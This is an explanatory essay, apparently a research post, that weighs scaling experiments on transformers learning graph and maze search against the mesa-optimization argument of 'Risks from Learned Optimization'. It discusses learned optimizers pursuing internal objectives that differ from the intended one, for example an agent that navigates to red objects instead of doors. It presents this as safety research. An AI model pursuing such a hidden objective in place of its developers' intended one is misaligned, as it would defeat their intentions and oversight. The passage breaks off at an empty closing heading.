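# What failed scaling experiments on learned search imply for mesa-optimization arguments

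## The claim that larger networks trained on varied tasks will learn to search

In AI safety research, mesa-optimization is when a training process, itself a kind of search, produces a model that also searches. While it runs, the model considers possible actions or plans and chooses among them using an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that capable models trained on varied tasks may well come to work this way, mainly because a search procedure can handle situations that training never covered and is a compact way to store complicated behaviour. They saw this as a safety risk because nobody writes down the objective that such a model searches by, and it could differ from the one its developers intended.

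The 2019 argument was theoretical, and the experiments that bear on it came later. Researchers trained networks on puzzles that call for search, such as finding a path through a graph or a maze, and some made the networks larger to see whether that helped. In several cases it did not. How much these results weaken the argument depends on what it predicted and on what "did not learn to search" means in each case.

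### Networks, training and the forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a sentence or a description of a maze, as a list of numbers, combines these with its parameters, and produces a score for each possible answer. The calculation is divided into layers, and each layer transforms the numbers, called activations, that the previous layer produced. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the number of layers fixes how many steps it can carry out in sequence. A network with eight layers does eight rounds of calculation whatever the size of the maze.

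Today's language models are built on the transformer, a type of network that splits its input into small pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each. In every layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and a further step then processes each token by itself. When a transformer writes text, it runs one forward pass per token and adds the new token to its input, so it can spread a long calculation over many written steps. Within a single pass, it cannot loop back to repeat a layer, whereas a recurrent network applies the same layers at every time step and carries its activations from one step to the next.

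Training starts from random parameters. A program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process, called gradient descent, repeats for thousands or millions of rounds. No one specifies the procedure the network ends up using to get its answers right, and identifying it afterwards can be very hard.

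### The base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings for ones with low error. They call it the base optimizer. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* serves as the opposite of *meta*, one level below instead of one level above). The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not to a smaller agent inside it.

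Suppose someone trains a network to read a maze and output a route to the exit. The network might memorize the turns for each maze in its training data, in which case it will fail on new ones. It might instead learn a heuristic, a rule that goes from features of the situation straight to an action without working through alternatives, such as always taking the passage that points towards the exit. This network will solve many new mazes but fail on those where the right passage first leads away from the exit. A third possibility is a solver, which follows the passages from the start, discards those that end in a wall, and returns the one that gets through. Only the solver performs learned search, meaning that it works through alternatives and selects by their consequences although no one programmed it to.

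All three networks may give the same correct route on an easy maze from the training data, so the route alone wouldn't show which network produced it. This matters because the 2019 definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its results. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no searching itself, since the search was carried out by the person who designed it.

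Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) set out nearly the same three possibilities in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, before they had results from training small transformers to find shortest paths through grid mazes. Some of their hypotheses fell on a continuum between heuristics and search, and they expected that even a network that searched would use heuristics, such as treating a long corridor as a single step. They also thought it fairly plausible that their models would learn no systematic search at all.

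Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" in a different sense in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. They mean a learned process within the forward pass that they think explains why transformers perform so well in general. Finding mesa-optimization in this sense is not evidence that a network makes plans.

### What should favour search, according to the 2019 argument

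Hubinger and colleagues listed features of the task and the training process that should make learned search more or less likely, but they did not predict that every large network would learn to search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" first argues that diverse tasks favour search. If training contains many situations that each call for different behaviour, gradient descent has to divide its tuning among all of them, whereas a search procedure can work on only the situation at hand (the paper gives a small formula for this trade-off). The paper then argues that pressure towards compact policies also favours search, where a policy is whatever determines which action the model takes in each situation. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and one general maze solver takes much less space to store than separate directions for a million mazes.

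A larger or more flexible network can represent more algorithms, and these are more likely to include some that search. Gradient descent must also be able to reach such an algorithm. Because it moves by small improvements, nearly every step along the way has to lower the error. *Risks from Learned Optimization* recognizes a difficulty here, since a large part of a search procedure may need to be in place before it helps. The last main condition is memory. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search, so the paper considers recurrent networks better candidates than networks that must answer in a single pass.

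Some features make a network less likely to learn search. A penalty on computing time should favour heuristics learned during training, and if programmers build a search routine into the system, the network has less need to learn its own.

Capacity is the condition that experimenters can most easily vary. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) expected more capacity to help networks learn to search, provided that training gave them some incentive to find a search procedure. But they also pointed out that a size limit encourages compression, because the network has to get as much performance as it can out of limited room. If both points are right, enlarging a network makes search easier to represent but also relaxes one of the pressures that were supposed to produce it. So their paper does not imply that bigger networks must search more when everything else is held fixed.

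### Why some negative results were expected

For many models of the time, developers used far more computation on training than on running the finished model. In such cases, Hubinger and colleagues conceded, it seems generally better for the base optimizer to do most of the optimization, which would produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. Later discussion tends to skip this concession. They thought that mesa-optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and that inducing it in a system of that time would probably require an artificial set-up designed for the purpose. Some tasks would never require it. For example, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training doesn't need to produce a network that searches.

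Evan Hubinger still held this view two years later on the podcast AXRP. He said he had no idea how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, and guessed that most systems at the time lacked the necessary structure. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He suspected that it relied on a lot of heuristics and not very much search, even though it looked as if it was trying to win.

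Hubinger qualified the concession in the same interview. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had summarized the paper as saying that search becomes likely when a model has a lot of computation available at run time relative to what went into training it. Hubinger agreed that more computation at run time favours search, but said that more computation in training does too. Longer training gives the process a better chance to find the simplest model that fits the data, and he expected that model to be one that searches. On that view, heavy training is no longer a reason to expect heuristics. The two positions are hard to combine into one prediction about a given network, since finding heuristics in a heavily trained model would fit the 2019 paper but not the view Hubinger gave in the 2021 interview.

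The premise about compute has also shifted. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) note that frontier language models now routinely write long chains of thought (intermediate reasoning) before answering. Each token requires another forward pass, so these models do much more computing per question than a model that answers at once.

Given this concession, finding that a single small network relies on heuristics is weak evidence against the argument. The trend across networks is more informative. If the argument is right, search should become more common, or easier to learn, as the conditions that favour it strengthen.

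### What a scaling sweep can show

A scaling sweep is a set of training runs that differ in only one respect, such as the network's size, its depth, or the amount of data. If larger networks learn a search task from fewer examples, or succeed from a greater share of random starting parameters, then the smaller ones lacked capacity. If size makes no difference, something else is preventing the networks from learning the task, at least within the range tested. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) saw such large differences between identical networks with different starting parameters that they had to repeat each run several times. They also accept that search might still emerge in models much larger than theirs.

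A flat line in a scaling sweep shows only that performance did not improve. People describe at least three different outcomes as a failure to learn search, and each affects the 2019 argument differently.

Sometimes a network learns a heuristic because the task allows it. Saparov and colleagues trained one transformer on graphs with randomly drawn connections, where the goal is usually only one or two steps from the start. It did badly when the goal was further away, even at distances that occurred in its training data, which they attributed to the rarity of such cases. An identical network did almost perfectly after training on graphs constructed to make shortcuts useless. A result like the first mostly reflects the training data, and it doesn't weaken the 2019 argument, since easy tasks were expected to yield heuristics.

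In other cases the network fails to learn the task at all. Xu and colleagues used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length extending from a centre, and asked for the first step towards a target at the tip of one branch. Nothing near the centre shows which branch leads to the target. Their small transformers first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which does no better than guessing. After that they either learned the complete strategy or memorized the training graphs. In the runs that ended in memorization, the task gave an incentive to search, but training still did not produce it. This outcome should worry a defender of the argument most, because it concerns reachability. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction between what a network can represent and what training discovers.

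A network can also learn an algorithm that works but that some people would not call search. In the runs that succeeded, Saparov and colleagues found evidence that the network keeps, for every point in the graph, a set of the points reachable from it, and merges these sets from layer to layer until the start and goal connect. They call this search. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best one by some criterion. Merging sets of reachable points doesn't involve listing plans or scoring them, so it is at best a borderline case under their definition.

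The LessWrong post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that borderline cases will be the norm. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to run through variations and relies on instincts shaped by years of doing so. Trained networks would likewise use a complicated stack of heuristics mixed with pieces of optimization procedures, with no point at which a model goes from not optimizing to optimizing. If that is right, whether a particular network counts as an optimizer is partly a matter of definition. The post also infers that small models will reveal little about search in large ones, which would weaken the evidence from both positive and negative toy results.

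### Looking inside a network

Behaviour alone does not distinguish a solver from a good set of heuristics, so much of the evidence comes from examining activations. A probe is a small, separately trained model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations, such as whether a given square lies on the route the network is about to take. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

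In a causal intervention, researchers change some activations partway through a forward pass and observe the effect on the output. If overwriting the stored position of the exit makes the route end at a different square, the network was relying on that stored position.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues planned to probe their maze models for each square of the future path and, in the longer run, to try changing a model's goal by intervening on its internals. *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a more demanding hypothesis, that a network that plans represents several candidate plans and an evaluation of each, and that probes could detect these. Finding the future path alone would establish only look-ahead, the use of information about future states to choose the present action, because a network can look ahead along one path without comparing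 it to any other.

These tools can miss some forms of search. *Searching for Search*, an earlier forum post, argues that a network may search over a compressed description of the problem that looks nothing like board positions or squares, and that the more compressed the description is, the harder it is to distinguish from noise. A later post, *Searching for Searching for Search*, calls the whole enterprise "conceptually fraught", perhaps so much so that it isn't worth pursuing. That may go too far, since Saparov and colleagues recovered a recognizable algorithm from their small networks. But if a probe for squares finds nothing, the network may still be searching over something else.

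### Three claims that need separate evidence

The 2019 argument runs together three claims that an experiment can easily pull apart.

One claim is that ordinary training sometimes produces networks that search, although no one built the search in. A single well-examined network is enough to establish this, and Taufeeque and colleagues offer their network as a "model organism" of a mesa-optimizer, a simple example for study. Other networks' failures to learn search can only show that it is less common, or harder to produce, than one might have thought.

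Another part of the claim is that networks will learn to search because search is simple. A network that learns to search isn't enough to show this, because it may have had no alternative. On the star-shaped graphs, nothing short of tracing a branch beats guessing, so a network's success shows that the task required a multi-step procedure, but not whether that procedure was also the most compact option. Hubinger told AXRP that search seemed to him relatively simple and likely to be learned, but that he had no really strong results to back this up, since no one understands well enough which solutions gradient descent prefers.

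The claim that matters most for safety is that the search serves an objective of the network's own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors, or it might navigate just as competently to the red objects. Path-finding experiments provide little evidence about such objectives because the goal is part of the input. The network receives a start and a target and finds a path between them, so it could search flawlessly without having a lasting preference for any destination. The 2019 paper itself only assumes that a system that searches has enough structure for coherent objectives to be expected, and a footnote says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

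## Path-finding networks that grew without learning more easily

Hubinger and colleagues argue that extra capacity makes search easier to represent but reduces the pressure towards compact policies. Widening a network therefore changes both at once.

If wider networks don't learn search more easily, the two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may matter on that task. Losing the pressure towards compact policies could matter a lot if a network sees the same examples many times, because a large network can memorize them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues generated fresh examples throughout training, so memorizing wouldn't help a network of any size, and their sweep comes fairly close to testing the first effect alone.

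### A path-finding task without shortcuts

The input to their networks is a directed graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way connections (edges), with no route that leads back to where it began. The network also receives a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must name the next vertex on a path from one to the other. It outputs only this single step, but to choose reliably it has to work out where each available step leads. One of the paper's examples has six vertices and five edges:

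```
8 → 3 → 6    (6 is the goal)
8 → 4 → 1    (dead end)
2 → 3
```

The network reads the edges as pairs of numbers in random order, followed by the start, 8, and the goal, 6. It can move to 3 or 4, and the right answer is 3.

Saparov and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search from the start before it can tell which way to go. It can find out by following the right branch until it meets the goal, or by following every wrong branch until it ends. The lookahead is the length of the shorter search, min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|), where P is the correct path and the Sᵢ are the other paths out of the start. In the example both lengths are two, so the lookahead is two. If the wrong branch stopped at 4, the lookahead would be one even with the goal twenty steps away, because one step would rule out the only alternative.

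They trained networks on three kinds of graph. The "naive" distribution has randomly drawn connections, and its graphs of up to 41 vertices almost never have a lookahead above six. The "star" distribution uses star-shaped graphs like those of Xu and colleagues, with the start at the centre.

The "balanced" distribution took more work. The program that generates it first picks a lookahead, with every value equally likely, and builds a path of that length from start to goal. It then adds wrong branches of the same length or one step longer. A network could still use shortcuts, such as identifying the start as the only vertex with no incoming edges. So the program attaches another chain that leads into the start, and adds vertices with varying numbers of connections, a few of them with very many. Finally it shuffles the labels.

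The networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples. The table gives their accuracy on graphs that were not in the training data. The last row is for a network whose balanced training graphs had a lookahead of at most 12.

| Training graphs | Naive test graphs | Star test graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
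| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

At long lookaheads, the accuracy of the network trained on naive graphs climbs from 26% to about 50%, but this is chance level, because a graph of 41 vertices has room for only one wrong branch of length 20. The network trained up to lookahead 12 remains accurate at 13 and 14 steps, but drops to 84% at 15 and to the same chance level by 17.

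So with suitable data, a very small transformer learns a procedure that works on graphs it has never seen. But the way the procedure works prevents it from handling much longer paths. It is therefore less clear whether the procedure is general in the way the 2019 argument says search is.

### How the network finds the path

To find the network's algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights one at a time and kept those that, when altered, lowered the score of the network's answer or disturbed another important weight. They then changed parts of the input to see what each of these attention operations depended on. They combined the operations into a map of how information moves from the list of edges to the answer, and called the algorithm path-merging.

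Take a path of nine vertices, numbered 0 to 8. In one of the trained networks, the merging ran roughly as follows:

- In layer 1, the activations for each vertex pick up the vertex just before it, so those for vertex 8 now include 7.
- In layer 2, vertex 8 copies from vertex 7, whose activations already include 6. Its stored set becomes {7, 6}.
- In layer 3, it copies from vertex 6, which has by now stored {5, 4}. Vertex 8 has everything back to 4.
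- In layer 4, it copies from vertex 4 and gets {3, 2, 1, 0}, which completes the path back to the start.

The network does the same merging for all the other vertices at the same time. The range can double with each layer, so a few layers are enough for long paths. This network worked backwards from the goal. Another seemed to search forwards in some layers and backwards in others, and Saparov and colleagues suspect the direction depends on the random starting parameters.

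If the search distance doubled at every layer, a six-layer network could search well past 20 steps. But only about 70% to 85% of the merges combined the largest sets available. The network had more layers than its training graphs required, so it could solve them with less efficient merges, and training did not reward it for improving. Saparov and colleagues give this as the reason the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails at lookaheads not far above 12.

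In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, the paper's method found an unbroken chain of merges on 92% to 99% of test graphs, depending on the lookahead, compared with almost none in an untrained network. But it also found path-merging on 88% of graphs with lookahead 5 in the network trained on naive graphs, even though that network answers only 26% of such graphs correctly. A network can evidently carry out the merges and still give the wrong answer, so finding them does not show that they determine the output. The paper also acknowledges that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

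### Whether merging sets counts as search

Path-merging fits the first half of the 2019 definition of an optimizer reasonably well, since it searches through possibilities. It covers every branch, and the network picks a step based on where it leads. It also stores no facts about particular graphs, much like the general maze solver Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

The other half, choosing by an objective that the system represents, is harder to satisfy. The network computes which vertices connect to which across the whole graph, and most of this work is unrelated to the particular start and goal. The procedure resembles filling in a table of connections and then reading off one entry. It only tests whether the goal is in a set, so it does not rank short paths above long ones. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' stricter definition, the network is a borderline case at best.

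I think the looser reading is enough for the question of capacity, which is whether training finds a general procedure instead of shortcuts, because path-merging is a general procedure.

Path-merging needs a place in the input for every vertex, which limits how far the result generalizes. A chess player is not given a list of possible future positions, so a network could not search them this way.

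### More vertices, then more parameters

Saparov and colleagues then varied two things in turn, starting with graph size. They kept the network at eight layers and increased the graphs from about 8 vertices to about 50. For each size, they trained 14 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, each on 236 million balanced examples. The share that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Writing the edges as English sentences ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus") gave similar results, so the number format did not explain the failures.

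The second sweep kept the graphs at a maximum of 31 vertices and widened the network from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, not counting those that encode the input, with four runs per size. Larger models were quicker to reach an early plateau, where the loss (the error measure that training reduces) is about 1. In the usual units, this corresponds to giving the right vertex a probability of roughly 37%, about what a network might achieve by guessing among the neighbours of the start. Getting from the plateau to a working search procedure was harder, and the paper reports "no discernible pattern" between a model's size and the training it needed for this step. A second set of models, built more like current language models and ranging from 2.2 million to 60.4 million parameters, also showed no benefit from size.

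This is a problem for the capacity premise. The balanced graphs gave the network a strong incentive to search, which was the condition Hubinger and colleagues attached to their claim, yet extra capacity did not make search easier to learn. Losing the pressure towards compact policies does little to explain the result, because memorizing could not have worked on a stream of new graphs.

However, the sweep was a limited test. Identical networks differed so much that four runs per size could have missed a moderate benefit. All the experiments used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, although the best value often changes with width. Most importantly, the sweep changed width, while the range of path-merging depends on the number of layers. If the smaller models already had room for the algorithm, extra width would have done little to help represent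 it.

### Letting the network write out its steps

Saparov and colleagues also tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps. The steps followed depth-first search, a standard method that follows one branch until it ends, then goes back to an earlier junction to try another. The network receives the graph and the vertices visited so far, and predicts the next vertex to visit.

Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, up to 47 vertices, although larger graphs took more training. When the maximum graph size was fixed at 35 vertices and models ranged from 0.4 million to 47.2 million parameters, the larger models needed fewer examples. But each example takes more computation in a larger model, and the small models needed less total computation to learn.

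Whether size helped therefore depends on how effort is measured. The larger networks found the procedure in fewer training steps, but not with less computation. In their formula for how training divides its effort, Hubinger and colleagues take the base optimizer's contribution to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. By that measure, the result modestly supports the capacity premise, though on an easier task than finding the path in one pass.

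The other written method, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The network first selects a visited vertex that still has an unexplored neighbour, then names that neighbour. Making the network larger did not help on graphs of up to 45 vertices. Saparov and colleagues found that the networks were good at selecting the vertex but poor at naming its neighbour when the graph was large, even though naming the neighbour looks simpler.

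The paper's introduction says these results suggest that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. Its conclusion more carefully leaves open the possibility that much larger models could succeed. It also names two changes that could make search easier to learn: a curriculum, which starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones, and looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. The conclusion fits the evidence better, since the largest model tested had about 60 million parameters.

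Two later theoretical papers study curricula. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns from rewards to explore trees. The transformer trains on trees one level deep, then on trees two levels deep once its success rate is high enough, and can then carry out depth-first search on deeper trees. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) derives a similar result for networks trained on written search traces, and finds that beyond a certain threshold each added layer doubles how far ahead the network can check before a move.

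Both proofs simplify the training considerably. The first freezes most of the weights before the second stage of training, and the other keeps the first layer fixed throughout. They show that gradient descent can learn a search procedure from a well-chosen sequence of examples under favourable conditions, but they don't show that the curriculum would have enabled the networks that failed on larger graphs to succeed.

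### When size helps without any search

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) did find a benefit from network size. Unlike in the earlier task, the network is never given the graph. Each training example contains two vertices from one fixed graph and whether a path leads from the first to the second. The network has to learn the graph in its parameters, and it is tested on pairs left out of training.

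The experiments used two types of graph. In a grid graph, the vertices sit on a grid and every edge moves one step up in a single coordinate. In a disconnected chain graph, the vertices form several separate lines. The networks had four layers and represented each vertex as a list of 32 to 1,024 numbers, with ten runs per setting. On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, larger networks had lower test error and approached perfect accuracy, but on ten chains of ten vertices each, they had higher test error and their accuracy did not improve.

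The larger networks may have improved on the grid without getting better at search, because a path exists exactly when no coordinate has to decrease. From position (1, 2) there is a path to (3, 4) but none to (3, 1). A network that has learned a pair of coordinates for every vertex can tell whether a path exists between any two vertices by comparing their coordinates, without tracing any edges. Roy and Saparov favour this explanation. On this explanation, the larger networks became better at what this report calls a heuristic, though it always gives the right answer on the grid.

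Their explanation for the chains is less convincing. They suggest that networks struggle because disconnected chains have no simple low-dimensional representation of this kind. But two coordinates are enough, though one is not. For the chains A → B → C and D → E → F, place A, B and C at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Moving along a chain raises both coordinates, while moving between chains always raises one and lowers the other. The same arrangement works for any number of chains. So a coordinate shortcut exists for both types of graph, but the networks apparently learned it for only one.

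The amount of data probably matters more. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% on graphs with 50 vertices and 80% on those with 100, but close to 100% on those with 200 or more, where each chain supplies many more connected pairs to learn from. On grids in more dimensions, too, enlarging the graph from 100 to 400 vertices helped more than widening the network, which barely helped.

The chain result may also show the second effect of capacity. A graph of 100 vertices has only 9,900 ordered pairs, and the networks went through the training pairs thousands of times. All the networks came close to perfect accuracy on those pairs, but the larger ones had higher error on the pairs left out, as one would expect if extra capacity let them store answers without learning the structure behind them. Roy and Saparov did not examine the networks' internals, so this explanation remains a guess, as does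 the claim that the grid networks compare coordinates.

### Training graphs that are too hard

Other recent work suggests that the effect of network size depends on which graphs are in the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers to mark every pair of connected vertices in random 20-vertex graphs with two-way edges. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they got almost none entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten vertices. Neither adding layers nor searching extensively over training settings fixed this.

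To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. A graph can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever two vertices share an edge and a 1 for each vertex paired with itself. The entries of its kth power, Aᵏ, count the k-step routes between each pair of vertices, so a nonzero entry means that the two are connected. One attention layer can combine three copies of what the previous layer stored, which triples the distance over which the network can detect connections. A network with L layers can handle distances up to 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three, and they prove that it cannot do better under mild restrictions on the weights.

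The simplified network can also use a heuristic, guessing that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. Whether it favours this heuristic or the matrix method depends on the training data. The matrix method is right on pairs within range, and gradient descent strengthens it. On connected pairs beyond that range, the method wrongly finds no path, and using the heuristic reduces the error. If such pairs make up a large enough share of the training data, the network favours the heuristic. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that were out of range, both the simplified networks and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

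On this account, a network can learn a shortcut from examples that are too hard for it, even though those examples seem to require search the most. Depth also matters indirectly, because each added layer brings more of the training graphs within range. This makes the failure of the deeper networks puzzling. Connected vertices in a 20-vertex graph are at most 19 steps apart, so three layers should have covered every training graph. The theorem applies to the simplified network, not to the standard transformers that failed. Something other than insufficient range must have kept training from finding the algorithm in those transformers.

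## Whether training can reach a search procedure

A network can be large enough to implement a search procedure that training never finds. Hubinger and colleagues define reachability as how difficult it is for the base optimizer to find a given algorithm. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may not reach a good algorithm that is surrounded by bad ones. Reachability then depends heavily on how well training can cross regions where performance doesn't improve. Hubinger and colleagues expected extra capacity to make search more reachable, so training should find search procedures in larger networks that it misses in smaller ones.

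### Why part of a search earns almost nothing

Take a star-shaped graph with three branches of four vertices each:

```
5 – 9 – 2 – 7 – 4
5 – 1 – 8 – 3 – 6       (6 is the target)
5 – 12 – 10 – 11 – 13
```

The network has to name the first vertex on the way from 5 to 6, which is 1. The easiest method is to work back from the target: 6 is next to 3, 3 is next to 8, and 8 is next to 1. This takes three lookups. A network that gets only the first two right arrives at 8 and still has to guess between 9, 1 and 12. It is right a third of the time, the same as a network that does no lookups.

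A half-trained network will do each lookup unreliably. As a rough model, suppose each lookup works independently with probability p, and the network guesses whenever one fails. The benefit of slightly improving one lookup is then proportional to the probability that all the others work. With three lookups this is p², or 0.01 if p is 0.1, which is close to what picking a vertex at random would give. For the same p, it is 0.1 on branches of three vertices and 0.0001 on branches of six. Partial progress therefore helps, but the benefit is ten times smaller for each extra step, and the noise of training can easily hide it. Once the lookups mostly work, every improvement has a large benefit. Learning should therefore stall for a long time and then finish quickly, if it finishes at all.

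Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, make a similar argument by counting. If each of l steps could use any of |C| candidate routines, there are |C|ˡ combinations, and only the one with the right routine at every step beats guessing. Ten candidates give 1,000 combinations for three steps and 100,000 for five. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first vertex alone grows at this exponential rate. The count is more useful for illustrating the difficulty than for predicting training time, because gradient descent does not try combinations one by one.

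### Networks that always guessed the branch

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write out the whole path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the target. They used teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the network the correct answer so far and asking for the next piece. This allows a shortcut. Once the path has left the centre, only one edge leads onwards from each vertex, so the network can look up that edge and copy its other end. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Because the cheat works for the rest of the path, training rewards working out which branch is right only at the first vertex after the centre.

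Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer starting from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. The networks could fit the training graphs perfectly but picked a branch at random on new ones. When the researchers supplied a random first vertex, the networks nearly always followed the branch starting there to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

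But transformers trained from scratch could solve the task if they wrote the path backwards, from the target to the centre. Each step is then a single lookup with its own reward. So the networks could represent a solution, and gradient descent could find it when the training signal covered each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried to block the cheat by replacing the earlier part of the path with placeholders. This worked on some easier graphs, but usually the networks could not fit even the training data.

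### Testing one depth at a time

Xu and colleagues avoided the cheat by asking only for the first vertex. Their graphs have k branches of m vertices each, and the target is m steps from the centre. The labels and the order of the edges are random, so neither gives a clue to the right branch. They left out m = 2 because the answer is then the target's neighbour.

A model that guesses among the centre's k neighbours is right 1/k of the time. Xu and colleagues count a model as able to plan at a given depth if it beats this rate for at least one of five values of k (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), by a margin that guessing would produce less than once in 100,000 tests. When k is 10 and there are 100 test graphs, the model must get at least 26% right, compared with 10% by chance.

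Each training run used graphs with a single depth and a single number of branches. If a model learned graphs three steps deep, the next run started from the original model again and used graphs four steps deep, so no model had trained on easier graphs first. The table gives the greatest depth each model learned. Qwen is a family of open language models, and the last number in each name is its size in billions of parameters.

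| Model | Graphs in each training run | Deepest level learned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 steps |

OpenAI did not offer public fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it through prompts alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. The model managed five steps when given only instructions and seven when the prompt included three solved examples.

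Model size helped more with the number of branches than with their length. The small transformer failed on ten branches even at three steps. Qwen 2.5-7B solved that case perfectly but could not learn four steps for any number of branches.

Xu and colleagues also enlarged the small transformer one dimension at a time, raising the number of layers from 8 to 16 and 32, the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and the width from 128 to 256 and 512. Every version failed at four steps. The widest version and the one with eight heads also failed at three steps with five branches, which the original had solved. Too little capacity is an unlikely reason for the failure at four steps, since eight layers should be plenty for three lookups. But the failures at three steps suggest that some of the larger networks were harder to train, perhaps because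 they needed different training settings.

The comparison across language models is harder to interpret, because they differ in pretraining and the larger ones received fewer graphs. GPT-4o received a thousandth as many training graphs as the small transformer and still got two steps further. It could already do four steps before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have added only one step to an ability it had from pretraining.

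The exact ceilings are also not very firm. Qwen 3-32B learned five steps with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned five steps with every number of branches except four. Nothing about the task explains this pattern. It looks like luck in individual training runs, so repeated runs might raise some ceilings by a step. The strict test also affects the ceilings. At six steps without examples, GPT-5.4 did better than chance for all five branch numbers but missed the threshold each time. In total, it got about 207 of 500 answers right, while guessing would give about 138. That difference is far too large to be luck, so its ceiling without examples is probably at least six.

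### From naming a neighbour to tracing the path

The small transformer's accuracy on new graphs shows its two stages of learning. Accuracy climbs to chance, 1/k, as the transformer learns to name any neighbour of the centre, and stays there for a while. In successful runs it then jumps to nearly 100%. In runs that end in memorization, it stays at chance while the error on the training graphs keeps falling. The rough model of unreliable lookups would predict this long plateau and sudden jump.

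The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages, and whenever they failed, they failed in the second. This is the clearest case of larger networks getting stuck on a heuristic, since Xu and colleagues know which heuristic it is and the task strongly rewards going beyond it. The small transformer failed differently on ten branches. It never finished learning to name a neighbour, so it probably lacked capacity.

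Transformers can fail to learn the search procedure even when the training graphs never repeat. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) trained eight-layer transformers to write out the whole path, using 100 million freshly generated graphs, and they failed even with only two branches of four vertices. In an earlier paper by Frydenlund, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), training ended as it did for Xu and colleagues, with accuracy on the first vertex rising on the training graphs but staying at chance on new ones. So networks seem to memorize when they fail to learn the procedure, and preventing memorization does not make the procedure easier to learn.

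The procedure in the successful runs may not count as search. Xu and colleagues examined the small transformer's attention just before it answered. With three or more branches, attention was concentrated on the path between the centre and the target, near the target in early layers and closer to the centre in later ones. This suggests that the network traces the path backwards, although they did not intervene on the activations to confirm it. Tracing back from the tip of a branch is a form of look-ahead, but it involves no comparison of alternatives, because each vertex has only one neighbour nearer the centre. The procedure that training had difficulty producing is therefore simpler than the search procedures that the 2019 argument is about.

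### Discovering a procedure and carrying it out

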